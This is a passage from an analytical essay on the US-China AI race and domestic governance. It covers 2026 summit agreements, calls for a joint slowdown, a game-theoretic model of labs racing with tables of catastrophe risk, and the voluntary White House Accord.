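Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to hold talks on AI. When Xi visited Washington that September, they agreed to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists both. The summit brought no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

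Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI in Shenzhen on November 19 (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. But Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). They did not resolve their dispute over chips (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

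These agreements would not allow a defender to stop racing, because they put no limit on how fast either country develops AI. A channel for incidents could keep one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. The promise about military decisions limits how a country uses AI but not how powerful its AI becomes, and a country with a decisive lead could break it. Bessent evidently sees agreement as something to add to racing. He said that competition between the two countries would not affect the promise, and that American labs still needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

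### Why the calls for restraint met resistance

In September, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic called for the United States and China to slow AI development together. Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal. Trump and Xi both rejected a joint slowdown, according to *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026). Trump wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president.

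Chinese resistance had different reasons behind it. George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, told Forlini that Xi saw AI as a rare chance to change the balance of technological power and did not need American permission to speed up or slow down. Babic, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, called Dario Amodei's essay an attempt "to hang on to a vanishing market lead".

Trump worried that the United States would lose its lead in a slowdown, while Chinese observers worried that a slowdown would preserve that lead. The same agreement could hardly do both, but nobody had proposed terms detailed enough to determine which it would do. The costly signal discussed earlier, a US offer to relax chip controls in return for a verified slowdown, would answer the Chinese objection but strengthen Trump's.

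Even asking for talks can look like weakness. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted to discuss AI because it feared Beijing was pulling ahead. Talks also faced practical obstacles. Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA told Forlini that Xi wanted a serious dialogue about the safety of the most advanced models, but that the two countries had not yet agreed on the role of government, or on which models to test and how.

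### A common rule at home

American labs race each other as well as China, and the US government can set rules that bind all of them. Gan's model shows why such rules could achieve much more than one lab's restraint.

Suppose one of the three racing labs considers finishing a month later. The delay would lower its expected payoff by about 2.75 percent: 0.25 percent because the payoff would come later, and 2.5 percent because the lab would be less likely to win. The risk of catastrophe would also fall, but only by a third as much as if all three labs waited. The lab therefore accepts the delay only if a month's wait by all three would lower the risk by at least 3 × 0.0275, or about 0.083. If a common rule delays all three labs, their chances of winning don't change, and each benefits from the full reduction in risk. A reduction of 0.0025 is then enough, about one thirty-third of what a lab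 would need to justify waiting alone.

The table shows what follows in Gan's main scenario. The 20 and 16 months are calculated from Gan's formula.

| What the labs do | Share of computing power used for capability research | Time to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One slows down as far as the common rule would require | 0.06% for that lab, 35% for the others | About 20 months for the others | 57% |
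| A common rule delays all three by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| A common rule sets the pace that is best for them jointly | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| All three race but use 25% of their computing power for safety | 75% | About 16 months | 54% |

The lab that slows down alone gives up almost all of its capability research, yet it achieves only 27 percent of the reduction in risk that a common rule would. Its rivals slow down a little in response, but they keep racing each other.

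These numbers describe a scenario based on the AI Futures Project's and are not estimates of what real labs will do. If racing carries a 25 percent risk instead, the common rule lowers it to about 4 percent. If the takeoff period lasts less than about 13 months, the calibration fails because no strength of contest makes the labs choose the assumed racing pace. The mechanism is more believable than the numbers because it requires only that labs gain by getting ahead of each other and that each counts only part of the danger it creates.

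The most serious omission for an American defender is China. The common rule would add 51 months, while Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. If the government could delay by only 12 months, the risk would still be 47 percent. To slow down further, a defender would need either an agreement with China or chip controls that worked much better than the present ones seem to.

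Gan finds that labs would also slow to the common pace if each immediately published every capability result, because no lab could then get ahead. But the results would reach foreign rivals too.

### Why the White House Accord does not slow the race

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as industry self-regulation. Each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team make sure the controls work, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. Amodei called the accord "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

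The accord contains no penalties and no limit on speed. In Gan's model it does not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before by getting ahead. But if its audits led every lab to raise its safety work from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, the risk would fall from 75 to 54 percent, even though the labs would offset part of the benefit by racing faster. With the same amount of safety work and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4 percent.

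Gan does not model how well the audits work. Outside auditors with enough access might also be able to check whether companies obey a speed limit, if the government later imposed one. The accord mentions laws may follow, but if Congress only made the accord's four layers compulsory, each company could still develop AI as fast as it liked.

### How a prize narrows the options

Denial, deterrence and agreement all reduce the chance that a rival finishes. How far they must reduce it depends heavily on the defender's prize motive. The table uses the build-or-pause game with L = 50.

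| Prize motive (W) | Stays out if the rival's chance of finishing is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 31% |
| 5 | 18% |
| 10 | 4% |
| 20 | Never stays out |

Suppose export controls lower a determined rival's chance of finishing to 60 percent, and an agreement with inspections cuts that to 30 percent. The pure defender can then stop racing. The racer with W = 5 needs stricter inspections before it can stop, and the one with W = 10 needs to be almost certain that its rival will fail. The racer with W = 20 would welcome the controls and use them to win.

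A mixed racer would also find it harder to threaten to sabotage every bid for dominance, because it would appear to be making one itself. A pure defender could open its own data centres to inspection, which would give its rival less reason to see the threat as cover for an attack.

Of the options in this section, only a domestic rule that binds every lab also works on labs that are racing to win. The labs in Gan's model don't fear a rival's dominance, yet they are jointly better off under such a rule. But a government has to impose it, and a government that wants its country to win may not want its companies to slow down.

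A mixed racer might therefore gain more by shrinking its own prize than by improving inspections. If the racer with W = 10 gave up half its prize, for example by committing to share the benefits of AGI, it could stay out of the race even if its rival had an 18 percent chance of finishing, rather than only 4 percent. The rival would also have less to fear from losing if it believed the commitment.
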